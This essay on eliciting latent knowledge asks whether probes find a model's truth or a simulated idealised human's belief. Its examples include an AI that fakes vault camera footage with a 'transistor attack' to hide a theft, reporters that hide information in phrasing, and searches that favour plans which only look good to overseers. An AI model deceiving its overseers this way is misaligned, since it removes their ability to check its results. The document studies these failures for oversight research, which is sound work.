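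One way to catch a reporter that copies a human viewer's beliefs is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the viewers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9 to fake the image. A viewer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as gone, so a reporter that copies the viewer is marked wrong.

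But a reporter could keep the same human network and use it better by checking all hundred flaws. It would then find number 9 and agree with the operator. Perfect inference is infeasible because some problems, such as working out what an encrypted message says, take far too much computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed only that the reporter does the best it can. It would still miss some of the operator's tricks, but only those that the predictor had also missed. The direct translator would be wrong about those too, so no training example would favour it.

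This best-inference simulator is $I_E(c)$ with limited computing power and with the video and the list of actions as its evidence. It fails when an attack depends on something that the human network doesn't contain. In the example from Christiano and colleagues, the AI exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. No human operator would think to do this, so the training data would contain no examples of it.

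Christiano and colleagues considered whether people could learn about the transistors first. They supposed that honest AI assistants speed up science, so that the operator can use newly discovered tricks and label a wider range of cases. The simulator can then switch to the best network that people could come to understand with the available computing power, and only an attack beyond what that network covers would fool it. Such attacks may well exist, because training a neural network to predict something can take less computing power than finding an explanation that people understand. For example, a future system that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computing power to train than one that also explains why a particular protein folds as it does. Educating the idealised person further therefore reduces the set of errors but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

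### The diamond behind a perfect fake

The table shows the claim "The diamond is in the vault" in four situations. In the third row, the trusted label comes from the operator who faked the image.

| What happened | Truth | Casual viewer | Idealised human | Trusted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
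| The operator took it and used flaw 9 to fake the image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The AI let a thief take it and used the transistor attack to fake the image | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |

The third row rules out the casual viewer's belief. Only the last row distinguishes the idealised human's belief from the truth. Nobody can label that row correctly, because people would say that the diamond is there.

To see how the speaker test would go in that last case, suppose the idealised person has ruled out every kind of theft they can check for, and thinks a safe diamond is 99 times as likely as a perfect fake. The video looks identical either way, so watching it again leaves their probability that the diamond is there at 0.99. The model has followed the AI's actions through to the corrupted memory and gives the same claim a probability of 0.01.

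Now Ben, who is as reliable as before, says in one prompt that the diamond is there and in another that it is gone. If both features respond to his word as evidence, the earlier calculation gives a swing of 0.04 for the truth feature and 0.07 for the idealised human's belief. Both swings are within the bounds of ±0.2 and neither reading crosses 0.5, so both features pass, even though one indicates that the diamond is almost certainly safe and the other that it is almost certainly gone.

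A more suspicious person, who knew that the AI searches for plans whose videos look good, might think a perfect fake as likely as a safe diamond and give the claim a probability of 0.5. That answer would at least prompt somebody to check. Burns hoped to recognise a human-belief feature by noncommittal answers like this one, but that works only if people realise that they don't know, and the person who gives the claim 0.99 doesn't.

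### Where the evidence runs out

Tampering makes evidence misleading, but evidence can also be lost. If every record of a conversation has vanished, a careful person can only guess at what was said. The model will usually be in the same position, because its training text has the same gaps. When evidence is lost, the idealised human's belief can therefore differ from the truth, but $I_E(c)$ differs from the model's truth feature only if the model has information that $E$ leaves out.

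Human concepts can also fail to fit a situation, although this causes less trouble than one might expect. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame the flu on miasma (bad air) and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten people catch the flu at a party, the AI could reasonably tell them that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern they call miasma. If a poisoner used the guest list to make the same ten people ill, the AI should say that miasma was absent. People who saw only the ten patients might blame miasma in both cases.

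A claim that no human language can express won't appear in a speaker test, because the researcher couldn't write it down. The more serious problem is that a mechanism people can't understand may change the answer to a question they can understand. Suppose somebody asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris". Normally the explanation is that he learned it at school. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, a tiny machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the answer instead. The school explanation is then clearly false, even if nobody understands the machine, but an idealised person who could only listen to Bob would still believe it.

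### Is truth just what ideal inquirers would believe?

Some philosophers have defined truth in a way that would close this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) associates Charles Sanders Peirce with the proposal that true beliefs are the ones people will accept "at the end of inquiry". In 1981 Hilary Putnam suggested that a true statement is one that would be justified under ideal conditions for knowing, which we can never quite reach. If either was right, truth and the belief of a sufficiently idealised person are the same thing, so we don't need a test to distinguish them.

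*Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) gives a counterexample, the statement "Conditions for inquiry will never be ideal". This is very probably true, but people inquiring under ideal conditions would see that their conditions were ideal and reject it. The counterexample works because imagining an ideal inquirer changes the world that the inquirer has beliefs about. In the vault, the same problem arises with "No human will ever check the pedestal", which may be true even though anybody who checked would disbelieve it.

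Alvin Plantinga's objection, which Wright generalises, is that defining truth by ideal conditions also implies that those conditions already hold. Let $Q$ be the statement that conditions are ideal, and suppose that "true" means "what people would believe if $Q$ held". If $Q$ held but people didn't believe it, $Q$ would be true without meeting the definition of truth. So if $Q$ held, people would believe it. That is all the definition requires for $Q$ to be true, so conditions must already be ideal. They aren't, so the definition must be wrong.

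Putnam later denied having meant that one set of conditions could be ideal for every question. He wrote that the ideal conditions for finding out whether there is a chair in his study are being in the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head. By that standard, somebody standing in the vault is the best judge of whether the diamond is there, and a brilliant person watching the video is badly placed to tell. This makes the theory more believable, but it does so by letting the evidence vary with the question. Wright points out that if good conditions mean *whatever it takes* to be right, even someone who thinks that truth has nothing to do with human inquiry can accept the theory.

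Wright also repairs the definition to say that if somebody judged a statement under good enough conditions, it would then be true exactly when they believed it. This avoids the counterexample because it only describes what is true when such conditions hold. It also leaves room for facts that nobody can now establish. Putnam's example was whether Lizzie Borden killed her parents with an axe. A witness could have known, but a careful historian today may have no way to find out and could be misled by the surviving records. So even if truth depends on what well-placed people would believe, it needn't match the belief of someone whose evidence is limited to $E$.

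There is also a purely logical reason to expect a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets out a proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963, having learned of it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, later identified as the logician Alonzo Church. Suppose that $p$ is true but nobody ever knows it. Then "$p$, and nobody ever knows $p$" is also true, but nobody could know it, because anyone who did would know $p$, which would make the second half false.

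$$K(p \land \neg Kp) \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \land K\neg Kp \;\Rightarrow\; Kp \land \neg Kp$$

The first step holds because knowing two things together means knowing each of them. The second holds because people can know only what is true, so if somebody knows that nobody knows $p$, then nobody knows $p$. The result is a contradiction. Either every truth is known by somebody at some time, or some truths are impossible to know.

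In the vault example, the statement would be "The diamond is gone, and no human will ever know it". A model that had followed the transistor attack might have good reason to give this a high probability. No human could know it, however well informed, because learning that the diamond is gone would make the second half false.

Dorothy Edgington's reply to Fitch is that someone in a different possible situation could know facts about ours. The reply suits the idealised human fairly well, since that person is imaginary. Someone outside the vault's world could conclude that the diamond is gone and that nobody in that world will ever find out. Timothy Williamson objected that it is unclear how such a person could think about our world in particular, because by "the actual world" they mean their own. Neil Tennant instead limited the principle that all truths are knowable to statements that someone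 could know without contradiction. This blocks Fitch's original argument by conceding that the principle fails for statements like the one about the vault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on where the proof goes wrong, if it does.

Fitch's argument shows that some gap may remain however much evidence $E$ contains, but it is of little use to a researcher. Nobody could put a trusted label on the statements it describes, for the same reason that nobody could know they are true. A faked camera image is a much more practical worry.

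### Would a model compute such a thing?

Burns argued that a model has little reason to work out a celebrity's opinion unless the prompt mentions that celebrity. It might seem to have even less reason to work out what an idealised informed human believes, since no such person wrote any of the training text. If the model never computes $I_E(c)$, perhaps a probe can't find it.

The simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe avoids this objection because the reporter does the reasoning itself, starting from the predicted video, so nothing has to be stored in advance. But their reporter can be a large network, while a linear probe is far too simple to check a hundred software flaws. A linear probe can find the idealised human's belief only if the model has already computed that belief or something very close to it, so the objection is stronger against linear probes.

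Models probably compute something close to the belief of an idealised informed human. Textbooks, court judgments and scientific reviews report what careful people concluded from the evidence they had, and a model that can work out those conclusions will predict such text better. When the evidence misled everyone, the text contains the mistake. Training on ratings from diligent experts would also reward answers that match what careful people would conclude. A separate truth feature helps with prediction only when the facts affect the text in ways that the experts' conclusions don't. Today's models may therefore have little reason to compute one, which fits Burns's guess that the models of 2022 represented only what a human would say.

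Researchers also can't rely on a complexity penalty to rule out a simulator of the idealised human, because the simulator could be simpler than the translator if the predictor is big enough. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters because a simulator must contain a whole human picture of the world, while a translator only has to find a few human concepts inside the predictor. But the simulator's size depends only on that human picture, while translation may get harder as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. For example, if the predictor represents a room as physical fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects before it can say how many people are there.

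They thought that penalising slow reporters was more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while a simulator has to reason again from a human point of view. This works only if the training questions are hard enough that the extra reasoning makes the simulator much slower. They could neither show nor rule out that the questions would be this hard.

### Does the difference matter if the two nearly always agree?

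One could reasonably object that this worry is excessive, because the feature would be very useful, and using it does no harm if it agrees with the truth on every question people ask. That seems right for checking the facts in a news article, since few readers would complain about getting the answer that the best-informed person in the world would give.

The argument is weaker when an AI system chooses what people judge. Suppose one plan in 100,000 protects the diamond and one in 10,000 loses it but hides the loss behind a perfect fake. The idealised human is then wrong about only 0.01 percent of plans, and a random sample of ordinary size would rarely reveal the error. But a search through a million plans would find about 10 that work and 100 that only appear to. If the system picks at random from the plans the idealised human believes will work, it will lose the diamond about 91 percent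 of the time.

The proportions are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them. If a system searches widely enough for plans that look good, and real success is harder to achieve than a convincing fake, it will find plans that look good but aren't. The relevant agreement is therefore on the plans the search selects, and it can be much lower than agreement on ordinary questions.

### Other simulated minds

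The Google DeepMind paper *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* argues that the idealised human is only one of many agents whose beliefs could be mistaken for the truth. It predicts that highly capable models will simulate many other agents, including superintelligent ones, and will represent those agents' knowledge in much the same way as their own. Some of these agents would have no human limitations. For instance, an AI with bad goals would probably have a good idea of what a well-behaved AI would believe. A model might also represent a near-copy of itself that is wrong about the claim a researcher is testing, because it is useful to work out what would follow from being wrong.

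The team doubts that a model would have few enough truth-like features to check one by one. Neural networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so the number of dimensions may not be much of a limit. The team's view conflicts with Burns's hypothesis that a model consistently represents only a few truth-like features.

The speaker test would rule out some simulated agents. The team suspects that some features appear only with particular prompts, and a feature that is present when Ana is the speaker but disappears when Ben is would fail. An agent that the model represents in every prompt would pass, whether or not it is human.

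Trusted labels would remove more of them, but eliminating near-copies could take many labels. If each of a thousand simulated agents were wrong about a different one of a thousand questions and right about the rest, a label on one question would eliminate only one agent. A researcher would therefore need all thousand labels to eliminate them all. This is close to the worst case for Burns's estimate, which assumed that each bit would halve the list.

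So far this is mostly an argument about future models, with little evidence behind it. The team tried to get CCS to find another agent's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken views. The resulting probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate, but the team still thought its hypothesis was probably right. They also found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from what they attribute to others. If so, researchers could search for that difference directly. The team spent some time looking for a property unique to a model's own knowledge and didn't find one.

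## Changing the evidence instead of the speaker

An idealised informed human's belief depends on the evidence rather than the speaker, so a test must change the evidence to distinguish that belief from the truth. A researcher can ask about things people have no way of knowing, or compare situations that look the same to people but differ in fact.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Suppose a model knows more than any person and has just two truth-like features, one for what a person would say and one for what the model itself believes. Burns proposed telling them apart with questions that only the model can answer. The first feature should be near 0.5, because a person wouldn't know the answer, while the second should be near 0 or 1. The researcher doesn't need the right answer, as long as it is clear that people don't know it.

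The quantity to compare is the average confidence across claims. The confidence for each claim is $|2f - 1|$, which is 0 when the reading $f$ is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0 or 1. Averaging the readings wouldn't work, because the result is 0.5 both when every reading is 0.5 and when half the claims read as clearly true and half as clearly false.

Each question should have two answers that are about equally likely beforehand, as with "Chemical A works better than chemical B". Otherwise, ignorance shouldn't give a reading near 0.5. For example, someone who knows nothing about a particular chemical should still doubt that it cures malaria, because hardly any chemical does. The researcher should also fit the probe on ordinary questions and then freeze it. CCS penalises readings near 0.5, so fitting it on unanswerable questions would push the human feature towards confident answers. Even a frozen probe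 can give confident readings for no good reason, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found with claims about invented places. It therefore makes sense to add some claims that can't be settled with the model's information either. Both features should be near 0.5 on these.

One reader of the proposal replied that a simulated person could be confidently wrong. People are often sure of an answer when they think they have all the relevant information, even if somebody has deceived them or they have missed a subtle detail. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people clearly have no opinion. Once researchers have used those questions to identify the feature that represents human belief, they can discard it everywhere, including where people are confidently wrong. The reader agreed that this might work, and it seems a good way to remove popular opinion.

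Burns's contrast works less well on the idealised informed human, who is ignorant much less often. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator LiDAR readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. The operator has the same readings as the drone's AI but can't interpret them, and so has no opinion about the shape of an object ahead, though someone with unlimited time might work it out. On questions like this, the idealised human can be as confident as the model, so the contrast would not distinguish them.

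The contrast does work if the model has evidence that the idealised person lacks, and that person knows it is missing. The person's reading should then be near 0.5, while the truth feature's reading stays near 0 or 1. But the contrast fails again when the evidence is misleading. In the earlier transistor attack, the idealised human's reading is 0.99 and the truth feature's is 0.01, so both have a confidence of 0.98.

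Another reader suggested testing scientific statements that researchers haven't settled yet but should soon. One could record every feature's reading now and grade it when the result arrives. Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as an example of how evidence can grow in this way. Astronomers had inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle's telescope observation in September 1846 corrected it by one degree. If a feature had favoured the corrected position beforehand, that would have been good evidence that it tracked more than the conclusions of well-informed astronomers. This approach needs a model that is ahead of the experts, and it can't help with facts that nobody ever discovers.

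Burns also considered a feature for what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI could be as well informed as the model, so confidence wouldn't help identify this feature. Burns's rough idea was that a system has to keep track of when it is deliberately lying, which should make its lies easier to predict from its internal representations. An idealised human who is honestly mistaken doesn't keep track of when they are wrong.

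### Two vaults with the same video

The Alignment Research Center, which published the diamond story, held a contest for ways to extract a predictor's knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. Its *ELK prize results* describe a family of entries that start from two predicted futures. In one, the diamond stays on its pedestal, while in the other, somebody hacks the camera and takes the diamond. The predicted video is the same in both, but the predictor's internal state differs.

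A human simulator answers "yes" for both futures when asked whether the diamond is still there, while a direct translator answers "yes" only for the first. This suggests rewarding a reporter whose answers vary more, which wouldn't require anyone to know which future contains the theft. The reward could depend, for instance, on how hard the answers are to predict or how sensitive they are to the predictor's state.

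The published counterexample is a reporter that works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then picks one using arbitrary details of the predictor's state as a random seed. If a person would put the chance of a hidden theft at 10 percent, it will report a theft about one time in ten, whether or not one happened.

A short calculation shows why rewarding variation can't fix this. Let $V$ be the video, $D$ the true answer and $A$ the randomly chosen one. If people's probabilities are well calibrated, then

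$$P(A = \text{no} \mid V) = P(D = \text{no} \mid V)$$

for every video. The pair $(V, A)$ then has exactly the same distribution as $(V, D)$, so no score based only on videos and answers can favour the truth. With a 10 percent chance of theft, both kinds of answer have a variance of 0.09. The random answer is right 82 percent of the time but catches only one theft in ten.

The speaker test could catch some reporters like this. Replacing Ana with Ben changes many activations, so a reading that depends on arbitrary details would often change too. But the reporter would still pass if those details came from a part of the activations that the speaker doesn't affect.

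Other entries rewarded *useful* variation. They trained a second AI to use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations or defending the sensors, and rewarded the reporter if its answers helped. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Some entrants therefore restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent. Even then, the reporter might encode information in details that the evidence leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Center gave prizes to entries that added these restrictions, because this counterexample needed an extra pessimistic assumption.

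Sam Marks's entry changed the evidence in small steps. A thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, and takes half as long on each new attempt. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The real events barely change between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the translator's answers should barely change, but the simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "safe". One could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state changes only slightly.

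However, a small change in the state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding "not" changes one word and reverses the fact. This problem clearly applies to language models, since a truth feature *should* jump when "not" is added to a prompt. Researchers would avoid it by applying the penalty only to staged series like the thief's attempts, where they would know how little the facts had changed.

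In his entry, Abram Demski tried to create cases in which the tester knows more than the video shows. The tester specifies a change, such as "the diamond is gone but the video looks the same". A search finds the smallest alteration to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, and the predictor recomputes everything that follows from the alteration. The tester then checks whether the reporter's other answers make sense. A simulator that relies on the video should fail this check, because it would still describe a safe diamond. But the reporter could read one part of the state as messages. The smallest alteration would then be a message describing the tester's request, and the reporter could simulate a person who had read it.

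A linear probe is probably too simple to decode such a note, so the idea may work better for probes than for reporters. A researcher could push the activations along each candidate and see which predictions change. Pushing a truth feature towards "the diamond is gone" should make the model predict that the thief's buyer will receive a real diamond, while pushing a feature for the guards' belief the same way should make it predict an alarm. The weak effects of pushing along the general truth direction, described earlier, suggest that this won't be easy.

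### Whether truth is simpler to read than a human's answer

Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating what the predictor knows. In a discussion of Burns's work, Christiano argued that their relative simplicity matters more than whether a method uses labels. If truth lies along a single direction, reading it takes one weighted sum. Computing what would look true to a person should take much more work, so any method that prefers simple probes would have a good chance of finding the truth.

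Christiano was less sure why a model would represent truth so simply once it understood things that people don't, but still gave the hypothesis better than even odds, at least for some time after models pass human level, and considered testing it a priority. Burns put the chance that future models would represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment at about 75 to 80 percent, mostly because developers might be able to adjust the prompts or training to make it true. Burns also hoped to combine enough requirements that only truth would meet them all, which might work even if truth isn't especially simple to read.

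The simplicity argument does little to rule out a belief that the model has already computed, because reading that belief takes just one weighted sum, as reading truth does. Models probably do compute human beliefs, as discussed earlier, so truth may be no simpler to read than those beliefs.

Christiano thought that stricter consistency checks could easily rule out the remaining truth-like features. One such check is that a feature that rates both "P" and "if P then Q" as true should also rate "Q" as true. One reader of Burns's proposal expected a superhuman model's own beliefs to do better on these checks than its simulation of people. That seems plausible for ordinary people, who often fail to notice what their beliefs imply. An idealised person with unlimited time would notice, so the checks offer little help in telling the model's own beliefs from its simulation of such a person.

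### Three kinds of change

The table compares the features on the claim "The diamond is in the vault". Each cell gives the value before the change, then after it. In the second row, a thief has already taken the diamond and faked the video, and an archive that few people visit then receives a report exposing the fake. The model represents the theft both before and after the report is added.

| What changes | Truth | Popular opinion | Idealised human |
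|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker: Ben replaces Ana while the diamond is safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| The evidence: the report becomes available | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The hidden facts: a theft takes place behind a perfect fake | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Changing the evidence separates all three, whereas changing the speaker doesn't separate any of them. The tester cannot know that truth starts at 0 until the report appears, but can then fill in that value and compare it with the readings recorded earlier.

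When the hidden facts change, nobody can ever fill in the final 0 in the truth column. A tester who knew about the theft would have evidence that the idealised human lacks. If the idealised human had that evidence too, their final value would also change to 0, and the two columns would match again.

Written prompts have the same problem. Suppose a researcher writes two stories in which a thief takes the diamond, one with a working camera and one with a perfect fake. For the claim that the diamond is still there, a feature that tracks what the guards could find out should move from 0 to 1 between the stories, while truth stays at 0. But an idealised person who has *read the prompt* knows about the theft in both, because whatever the researcher writes is evidence for that reader. The reader's belief therefore always matches the truth.

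Researchers can still rule out that a feature tracks the judgments of people who know less than they do. The Alignment Research Center considered a series of evaluators, $H(1), H(2), \ldots$, each with more time or more scientific knowledge than the last. A tester at level $N$ can expose features that track the judgments of any lower-level evaluator. A reporter trained on levels 1 to $N$ might learn to report the truth, but it might equally learn to report what $H(M)$ would conclude, for some $M$ above $N$. If that evaluator misses some kind of tampering, the reporter will too. Labeling each training example with its level would discourage the reporter from imitating one fixed evaluator, but the reporter would then have to extrapolate to levels beyond its training data, and it could do so badly.

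*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes something similar for language models. The method trains a model with oversight of varying quality, then tries to draw out the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator when people use it. If the ideal evaluator is an excellent human judge, the method can at best recover what that judge believes. If "ideal" means always right, no example from a fallible evaluator shows the model what that would require.

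Some contest entries randomly removed parts of the input, so that a simulator would have to work out what a person could see. The Center replied that a simulator could give the best answer available under that uncertainty and still be much simpler than a translator.

Friedl and colleagues proved a related result about training on feedback. They consider agents that do as well as possible in every situation. An "evaluation simulator" is an agent that answers as its evaluator would. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the method doesn't favor some equally capable agents over others. That condition may not hold for a method that favors simple agents or examines their internals.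 The theorem therefore neither rules out success with probes nor gives a reason to expect it.

A researcher who can't tell which feature is truth could use several. One reader of Burns's proposal suggested treating a plan as bad if *any* sufficiently consistent and prominent feature marks it as bad. In the vault, the truth feature's 0.01 would then set off an alarm despite the idealised human's 0.99. If truth is among the features, the alarm catches every problem the model detects. But it also goes off when people would wrongly reject a good plan, and with many simulated agents among the features, it might go off almost constantly.

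### Experiments that hide things from a character

Several recent experiments examine a model's activations while varying what a character can see. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. A sentence states whether one character can observe the other, and the model has to say what that character believes is in the other's container. If the character couldn't see, the right answer is "unknown".

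The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on both versions. They then took activations from the version where the character could see and copied them into the other version. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying those for the question and answer worked only after layer 31, and copying both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards. The model therefore seems to record who can see whom, then look this up when it processes the question.

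*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses stories in which two characters paint an object different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter the observer saw changed the belief that Qwen2.5-7B attributed to the observer in 99 percent of cases. That figure comes from the model's answers, but another experiment altered the activations directly. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the small component that selects a character's belief lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, and removing the component that selects reality lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100 to 2 percent. Each removal had almost no effect on the other kind of question.

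Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, used videos of a simple grid with three rooms, where a closed door blocks a character's view. They trained probes on the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video, a video and text model. Many heads from the middle layers onwards contained information about the character's belief. In one head, examples formed four separate clusters according to whether they were labelled right or wrong for the character's view and for an all-seeing view. The all-seeing label does not cleanly measure truth, because it marked an example as wrong if it used the wrong perspective, even when its conclusion was correct.

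In all three experiments, the researchers knew the facts and included them in the model's input. The results help separate truth from what a character in a story believes, but not from what an idealised person with the full input would believe, because that person would agree with the truth in every case. No published experiment appears to read a model's features while varying a fact hidden from every human.

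A simulation could come close. A program could decide at random whether a theft takes place, record the outcome without revealing it, and give people only the video while giving the model measurements that people can't interpret. Those records would supply the missing truth labels. The Alignment Research Center objects to training in simulation because realistic simulations may be very hard to build, and a reporter that translates honestly in one may not do so in the real world. As with any other labels, an idealised person who had read the records would also agree with them.
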